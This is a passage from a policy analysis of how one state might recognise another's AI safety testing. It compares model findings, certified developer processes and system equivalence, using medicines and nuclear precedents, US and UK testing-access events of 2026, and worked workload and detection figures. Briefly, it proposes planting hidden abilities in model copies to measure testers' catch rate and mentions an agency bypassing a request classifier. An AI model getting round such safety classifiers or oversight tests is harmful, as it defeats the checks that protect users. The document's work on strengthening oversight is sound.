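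The two sides have widened the agreement gradually. They added other veterinary medicines in May 2023, and the FDA has since found 18 of the EU's veterinary authorities capable, as well as all 27 authorities for human medicines, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Also in 2023, EU authorities agreed to try recognizing some FDA inspections in third countries, according to EMA (2023). B would want a similar arrangement if A's institute tested models from developers outside A.

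The savings were modest at first. By the time the FDA had recognized all 28 countries, it had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. EU inspectors had done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs. The FDA had deferred between five and six inspections for each authority assessed, in a region with more than 1,000 registered drug production sites, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe*. In 2019 the agreement let the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25 per cent, according to the agency's quality report, quoted in the trade article *MRA*. The agreement was in full operation for only half of that year, so later savings may be larger.

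### What it would take B to judge A

The FDA took eight months after signing the new annex to recognize its first eight inspectorates, and another 20 months to recognize the rest. Before signing, it had already observed some audits and taken part in years of joint pilot projects. B would be judging one state instead of 28, but factory inspectors work from detailed written standards, and those who test AI for weapons risk mostly have none. The FDA's food safety arrangement with Canada came three years after its teams had visited. For AI, one to three years from first talks to signature seems a fair guess.

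The labour is easier to compare across the options than to estimate exactly. The following figures are invented, apart from the interval between releases. They assume five developers, each making a material release every 42 days, which was Anthropic's average in the summer of 2026. B spends 20 working days on each finding (two people for two weeks) and 60 on each developer's audit file (three people for four weeks). To judge A's system, B sends four teams of three people for two weeks, or 120 working days, and spends twice that on documents and the report.

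| Option | Working days before each signature | Signatures in the first year | Working days in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finding | 20 | 43 | 860 |
| Certified process | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| System equivalence | 360 | 1 | 360 |

On these assumptions, system equivalence takes 18 times as much work as a finding before B can accept its first model, but less than half as much work over the year. The advantage disappears if A changes so much that B has to start again every five months. The table leaves out monitoring after signature, which would add most to the last two rows.

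Two full-time officials could do 360 days' work in a year, so labour is not the main obstacle. The greater danger is that A's system will have changed before they finish. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the American testing institute hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. A report on the institute's leadership and independence written that spring would have been out of date by autumn.

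The FDA's practice of judging each inspectorate separately would also be hard to apply. Several American bodies test AI models or decide what the tests mean, and one of them, the NSA, is an intelligence agency. B could visit the civilian institute and read its procedures, but few foreign officials would get to watch the NSA at work.

### Why the best evidence is hard to share

A medicines inspector can give a foreign colleague a full report while risking little beyond trade secrets, but the evidence from tests of AI weapons risk can help an attacker. If a model gives a beginner working instructions for one step in producing a pathogen, the transcript that proves the danger also contains the instructions. If a model finds a way into widely used software, the test report describes an attack that works until someone fixes the software.

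A may also classify the questions, because specialists writing a realistic test may draw on intelligence about what a hostile group is attempting, and the questions would then reveal what A knows. In a critical article, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the US government can and can't detect.

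Secrecy weakens part of the case for recognizing model findings. B could readily accept adverse findings because the testers could show how they got dangerous help from the model. When that help concerns a weapon, A may have to withhold the record of how they got it. A could then send B full reports on the models that passed but only vague warnings about those that failed. B could still act on the warnings, since a false alarm only delays a product, but it would have to trust A.

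Secrecy also causes problems within B. Its intelligence service might be allowed to read A's evidence while the officials who decide on market access aren't. If B refuses a model and the developer goes to court, B may be unable to show the judge why.

### What A can offer instead

| What A offers | What B learns | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A pass or fail result | A's conclusion | Whether the test would have caught a dangerous model |
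| A description of the method | Who tested the model, for how long, with what access and against what threshold | Whether the testers did the work well and asked the right secret questions |
| A test run in A's facility, with B's experts present | That A's staff can run the test, and how the model did that day | Whether A is as careful when nobody is watching, and whether the product on sale is the same |
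| A run of B's own questions in A's facility | How the model does on questions that A didn't write | Dangers that neither side thought of |

A pass or fail result is the easiest to share and the hardest to interpret. Suppose B thinks that one in ten models of this class is dangerous, and that A's test wrongly fails one harmless model in ten. If the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed is

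0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.024

or 2.4 per cent. If the test catches only 30 per cent, the chance is about 8 per cent, hardly better than before the test. A would report "pass" either way.

B can learn something about the catch rate without seeing any of A's test questions. It could send A 20 copies of a model, ten of them with a planted harmless ability, and ask A's testers to identify those ten. If they found eight, the 95 per cent interval for their true catch rate would run from about 44 to 97 per cent. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous would then lie between well under 1 per cent and about 6 per cent, which is a wide range, but B would otherwise have no figure.

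However, this check measures how well A's testers bring out hidden abilities, not whether A's secret questions cover the right dangers. It works better for cyberattacks than for biology, because the planted ability could be a real attack on software that everyone has already patched, while nobody should plant a real ability to help make biological weapons.

The third and fourth rows require B to have experts whom A is willing to admit. A practical arrangement would be for two or three of B's specialists to get security clearance in A, watch the tests, read the records there, and take home only conclusions that both sides had agreed on. B's ministers would then be relying on their own people as well as A's word. Because those specialists couldn't explain their reasons to colleagues, B would have to choose them very carefully. States that already share intelligence could set this up fairly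 quickly, while others might wait years for the clearances.

Secrecy limits the recognition of model findings most, because a finding consists almost entirely of test evidence. An auditor of a certified process can read secret files on the developer's premises and report only on how the developer handled them. State B can openly examine most of State A's national system, including its laws, staff and budget, but not the casework, which would be most informative.

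### The American order of June 2026 and its unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity 60 days to set up classified cyber assessments of AI models. The NSA's director uses these assessments to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the text published by the White House, agencies are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but there is no provision for sharing them with foreign governments.

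The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't set up any assessment of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien's collection of comments from their policy institute, includes one colleague's recommendation to add these risks.

Under the voluntary framework the order called for, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and help choose the trusted partners that will receive the model after the government does. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government gets access for at most 30 days, so a developer could offer a week and still take part. B would therefore need to know whether a federal finding made under the framework rested on a month's work or a few days'.

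The White House finished the framework around 1 August and discussed it with companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. If this account is right, open-weight models fall outside the framework. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible. That would suit B, because the government would test nearly the same product that B's citizens get, but it would leave the developer little time to fix anything.

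Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued on 1 September for the framework's release, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. These details come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a small website's account of the government's index. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that the administration declined to produce key documents.

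The index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claims disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Most of the other records identify trusted partners, whose names officials took from developers' confidential customer lists. This suggests the partners are mainly companies rather than allied governments, though outsiders can't check.

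Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that the guidelines are really meant to give the US government a head start on new means of attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. This is a good reason to hide the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but a much weaker one to hide how long testers get, which version they receive and who reviews the results. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* said that even unclassified material shouldn't be broadcast to everyone.

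B would need that procedural information before it could use even a method description from the United States. Whether a model is "covered" depends on its cyber capabilities, not on whether its safeguards are adequate, and a developer can still release a covered model. The result alone would therefore tell B that a model was powerful, but not that anybody had judged it safe to sell.

The civilian institute could in principle fill the gap, since it used to publish its findings, but it stopped. The Associated Press reported this as fact in November, adding that Congress began asking for the reason in August. Officials likely ordered the institute to stop, though the evidence for this is weaker. Unnamed people quoted by Hindustan Times said that officials gave the instruction in June and that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among them. The White House's reply in the same article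 neither confirmed nor denied this.

The institute may now also be less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties might bring the institute more money and influence. B can't tell from outside which is happening, so it would need to ask who may edit a finding before the institute shares it.

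### How Britain lost early access to American models

Until September 2026 the United Kingdom could partly avoid these problems because American developers let AISI test their models directly. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and, for the first time, left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was available only to a set of US organizations. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that British officials feared Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed the leading models.

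AISI had kept some of its access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He added that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's test of Astra fits that policy only if American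 testers had already seen the model. It is unclear whether the request also explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, because the company's quoted explanation didn't mention it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence for the reversal is therefore one newspaper's account, and it is unclear what would happen if the administration changed course again.

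Forty days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal, and in that time Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. AISI's experience and much larger budget couldn't make up for a missing model. If B had been relying on British findings, it could have lost some of them because of decisions in Washington and San Francisco, through no fault of its own or the United Kingdom's. B should therefore ask where A's institute gets its models, and require A to tell it at once when a developer refuses access.

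The United Kingdom didn't need the models if American testers were examining them and sharing their findings. The Americans may have done so privately, but the US institute had published almost nothing since June. A state in this position loses the chance to test and may have no findings to recognize instead.

The Americans said they went first to secure US systems before foreign partners received a model that might be able to attack those systems. That was reasonable, and B would probably do the same with a model developed on its own territory. An agreement could give the home government a fixed period, say the first 15 days, and then let the partner's testers in before release. The memorandum the US and British governments signed in 2024, as announced, contains no such promise.

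## How agreements can combine the three

State B can combine different kinds of recognition, as regulators that work together usually do. The US–EU aviation agreement, for example, covers whole systems and manufacturers' approved processes for minor changes, but keeps a second review for some difficult subjects. Two British arrangements show how a regulator can decide whose findings to use and how closely to check each one.

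### Medicines approved abroad

Since January 2024, a company applying to the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to sell a medicine has been able to use an approval from the regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States or the European Economic Area. The rules below come from the September 2025 version of MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*. A July 2026 revision added a section on scope and clarified when timetables can be extended, according to the document's update history (2026).

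The list works as a judgment on foreign systems, because a company can't use an approval from a regulator outside it, however good the assessment was. But an approval from a listed regulator only qualifies the company for a shorter timetable, and MHRA still assesses each medicine by one of two routes.

| | Recognition A | Recognition B |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 60 days | 110 days, plus up to 60 for the company to answer questions |
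| Age of the foreign approval | Up to two years | Normally up to ten years |
| Which medicines | Those with the same manufacturing process as the foreign regulator approved and no listed complication | Those with any listed complication, such as a first-in-class active substance, a conditional approval abroad or newer safety data |

A purely national application takes 150 to 210 days, according to the supplementary guidance to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*. If MHRA has major objections that the company can't resolve in 60 days, the application may move from route A to route B. If major objections remain at day 110, MHRA consults an expert commission and switches to the 210-day national timetable. MHRA can reject any application whose evidence it finds too weak. Despite its name, the procedure counts as reliance under WHO's definitions.

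MHRA also sees how the foreign regulator reached its decision. The company must hand over the complete assessment reports, unredacted except for personal information, and disclose any refusal or withdrawal by another listed regulator. The foreign regulator must have done a full assessment of its own, which prevents a chain of countries from approving a medicine that only one of them has examined.

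Each factory needs a current certificate of good manufacturing practice. MHRA can use partners' inspections to check this, much as the US and the EU do under their medicines inspection agreement. One application can therefore depend on a trusted regulator, a finding on the medicine and a certified manufacturing process.

Companies save more time with approvals from some of the listed regulators than from others. Those applying with a European approval can expect a decision in 60 days, while other applications may take longer, the head of the procedure told Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*. This is presumably because European requirements are closer to British ones. B could likewise trust two partner states equally but find one state's reports much easier to use.

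Companies can send later changes to a medicine through the same procedure once the foreign regulator has approved them, though MHRA may require a national review where the UK's circumstances differ. The British approval is otherwise independent and stays valid until MHRA acts, even if the foreign regulator withdraws its own. The company must report any safety reason for the withdrawal as soon as possible. B should choose the opposite default for AI and suspend acceptance as soon as A withdraws a model. Losing a medicine suddenly may harm patients, whereas most users of a suspended model could go back to an earlier version.

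### Reactor designs reviewed by two countries

In September 2025, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) renewed their cooperation agreement and announced a plan to review reactor designs faster. Each would lead on parts of a review, and they would "mutually recognise each other's assessment", according to ONR's *Nuclear regulators renew transatlantic collaborative agreement* (2025). If one had already assessed a design, the other would accept as much of that work as it could. They aimed to review a design within two years. S&P Global reported that, according to the British government, permits usually took about three or four years.

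Both regulators still made their own decisions, so this too is reliance. The two governments repeated the two-year target a few days later in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which isn't legally binding. The memorandum also covers their AI testing institutes, but for these the governments plan only to work towards best practices, understand advanced models better and exchange staff.

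The British nuclear regulators (the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales) explained how they use foreign regulators' work in a joint policy of May 2026, *Leveraging international regulators’ assessments*. They "cannot simply adopt another regulator's decision or judgement", because international conventions require the UK to have an independent nuclear regulator. They ask how much of the foreign assessment they can see, how closely the other regulator's standards and methods match their own, and how serious and novel the hazard is. Depending on the answers, they confirm the foreign work, examine selected parts or do a full assessment themselves.

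The policy includes two earlier examples. The fuel and control rods for Holtec's SMR-300 reactor were standard designs that many reactors use and the NRC had already assessed, so ONR only checked that the reactor would keep them within their proven limits. ONR looked more closely at the reactor building of GE Vernova's BWRX-300, which uses a construction method new to British reactors. American and Canadian regulators had assessed the method together. ONR held workshops with both, checked a sample of their findings and examined topics they hadn't yet considered. Using the two regulators' assessments still shortened ONR's own.

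However, some regulator has to review a design first. According to *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (ONR, 2026), ONR had few opportunities to share work on the SMR-300 because it expected to make the first formal judgment on the design as a whole. A regulator that goes second also needs to do its own review. The NRC has already granted a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming, and TerraPower's British application builds heavily on the American safety evaluations, according to NEI Magazine's *TerraPower starts UK GDA*. The British regulators still began their own three-step assessment in 2026 (ONR, *TerraPower Natrium 3 Step Generic Design Assessment starts*, 2026).

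ONR can safely choose a light check because it has specialists who could do a full one if something looked wrong. B has few specialists and no testers, so it can copy ONR's sorting but not its full assessment. Secrecy is also a bigger problem for B. The British regulators take only limited assurance from heavily redacted reports, and for AI weapons risk the most serious findings will often be the most heavily redacted.

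### A combined agreement for AI

The agreement below is a construction for comparison, not an existing proposal. It borrows from both British arrangements.

B first does a limited review of A's system, which A must pass before B uses any of A's findings. B checks whether A's institute can get a model before release with the safeguards off, whether A's regulator can restrict a model, whether A has enough specialists, and whether A will tell B about bad results. B repeats the review every year. If A passes, B adds it to its list but doesn't commit to accepting whatever A allows. In late 2026 only the EU has these powers in public law, and it has barely begun to use them.

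Minor updates go through the developer's certified process. A and B agree on a list of changes that count as minor, such as training only for better translation. The developer tests each update, notifies both governments on the day of release, and compares the new version with the previous one and with the last one A tested. A's institute fully tests a random sample of these updates.

A model near a weapons threshold needs a separate finding from A's institute before B accepts it. As on MHRA's list of complications, any one of these triggers is enough:

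- The institute's own quick tests put the model within an agreed margin of the threshold.
- The developer treats the model as having reached the threshold, even as a precaution.
- The model is significantly more capable than the last version the institute tested.
- The developer adds a new kind of tool, or loosens a safeguard against biological or cyber misuse.
- B asks for a finding.

Once the institute has issued a finding, the certified process again covers minor updates to that version. The developer supplies the final version 30 days before a release that needs a finding. The finding must be based on the institute's own tests, so A can't pass on a finding it accepted from another state. If A gets an adverse result that it can't share, it must tell B within two days that such a result exists, and B suspends acceptance.

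### One year under four agreements

Four things happen to the developer's model after its January release:

- On 10 February, the developer trains it to translate better. Nothing dangerous changes.
- On 10 April, the developer adds code execution and database search. Its tests miss that the model can now help a science graduate past a laboratory obstacle.
- On 10 July, it replaces the request classifier. A's security agency soon finds a way round the new one, using a classified method.
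- On 10 October, it releases a version that is much better at biology and hacking.

In this example, testing a model and accepting the finding take 30 days in total, the developer's auditor comes every January, and A's regulator can restrict a model. The events in the table are separate, so a problem in April doesn't carry over to July.

| | Model findings only | Certified process only | System equivalence only | Combined |
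|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: routine update | B, on release day, sees that its finding has lapsed. It can require the old version for 30 days | Only the developer checks, before release. B keeps accepting the model | A's regulator may look at any time. B keeps accepting the model | B gets notice on release day. It keeps accepting the model and can ask for a test |
| April: missed danger | A's institute, by 10 May. B can refuse the tools | The auditor, in January at the earliest. B can then suspend the certificate | A's regulator, if and when it retests. B can only ask A to act | A's institute, before release. B can refuse the tools |
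| July: classified result | A's agency, within weeks. B has no usable finding and can refuse the model for that reason | A's agency, within weeks. B can act only if A warns it | A's agency, within weeks. A can order a repair, but B may never hear of it | A's agency, within weeks. B gets a bare warning two days later and suspends acceptance |
| October: large capability gain | B, on release day, sees that it has no finding. It can wait until 9 November | The developer, before release. B accepts the developer's judgment | A's regulator, if it tests before release. B accepts A's decision | A's institute, in the 30 days before release. B can decide by release day |

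In February, the combined agreement lets B keep a valid finding after an update that changed nothing important. In April and October, it works better than an agreement on findings alone because testing happens before release. B could get most of that advantage by adding an early-access clause to an agreement on findings, without the other parts of the combined agreement.

The certified process fails in April because B is relying on the procedure that missed the danger. The combined agreement does better only if A's testers notice what the developer didn't. If they miss it too, the danger may go unnoticed under all four agreements until somebody finds better prompts or misuses the tools.

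System equivalence works well in July if A acts. A can order a repair without explaining it to B, and the repair protects users in B and makes the model less useful to attackers in third countries. But A's security agency might prefer to keep the weakness secret and exploit it. The combined agreement obliges A to send a warning in that case, though B couldn't easily tell if A failed to send one. Even an honest warning would be of limited use, because B could suspend the model but couldn't tell its hospitals what to protect themselves against.

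### What the combination costs

The earlier invented figures for B's workload give a rough idea of the cost. With five developers and 43 releases a year, B spent 860 working days on findings alone, 300 on audit files alone and 360 on a full judgment of A's system. Suppose the limited review takes 120 days and a quarter of the releases, about 11, need a finding. The combined agreement then takes

120 + 300 + 11 × 20 = 640

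working days. That is about twice the work of either a certified process or system equivalence, but a quarter less than findings on everything. The saving disappears at 22 findings a year, or about half of all releases.

The real share could well be higher than half. If other developers follow Anthropic and, as a precaution, treat models as having reached a threshold, almost every new leading model will need a finding, and the certificate will save work only on the updates between those models. B could reduce the number of findings by raising the threshold, but it would then accept more models on the developer's word.

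### Who decides that a model is near a threshold

The combined agreement fails if the developer alone decides which models are near a threshold. In April, the developer's tests miss the danger, so the developer would class the new tools as harmless, and A's institute, which might have found the danger, would never examine them.

The effect can be large. The earlier illustration assumed a 2 per cent chance per release that the developer misses a dangerous capability, and a full retest by A that catches 70 per cent of such misses. Over 12 releases, the results depend heavily on how A's institute gets its cases:

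| How releases come to get a full retest | Chance of at least one undetected danger |
|---|---|
| The developer refers those it considers risky | 22% |
| A's institute picks a quarter at random | 18% |
| A's institute screens every release with quick tests of its own, which flag 80 per cent of the missed dangers | 10% |
| A's institute retests everything | 7% |

The first figure is the worst case, since a developer might refer a model whose scores were close to the threshold. The third figure assumes that the quick tests and the full retest don't share blind spots. Even so, A's own screening provides most of the benefit of retesting every release. A needs early access to every release, including those the developer calls minor, but most need only a few days of testing.

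A's institute isn't neutral either. It may want a shorter queue, and its government may want the country's developers to keep selling abroad. B therefore needs its own right to request a finding. The agreement should cap these requests, perhaps at three a year for each developer, because B could otherwise use them to delay foreign competitors. The developer should be able to move a model to closer testing but never to lighter testing.

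### Whether an international institution could decide

States A and B may still disagree about a particular model, and an international body might judge it more fairly than either of them. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September 2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission suggested exploring such a body.

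The Call urges UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It doesn't mention recognition between states or define the thresholds. It also doesn't specify who would decide that a model has crossed one, which someone would have to do before the institution could convene states. "Enable verification" could mean that the institution would test models itself, approve other testers or help them get access.

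Of the institution's functions, setting standards would help B most directly. The institution could define the margin around each threshold and update the list of triggers, which would leave A less room to choose definitions that suit its own developers. It could also settle disputes that don't depend on secret evidence, such as whether the April tools count as a new kind of tool.

Judging individual models would be much harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call by 22 September, although it remains open for endorsement. Without the United States, the institution would have no assured access to most of the leading models. A government that won't show a classified test to one close ally is also unlikely to show it to a body answerable to many states.

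Other parts of the Call could help B sooner. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. If A put these measures into law, it would pass B's entry review more easily, even if the institution were never created. Until such a body has access to the models and staff cleared to read the results, A's institute will have to make the near-threshold judgment, and B will be able to demand a finding when it disagrees.
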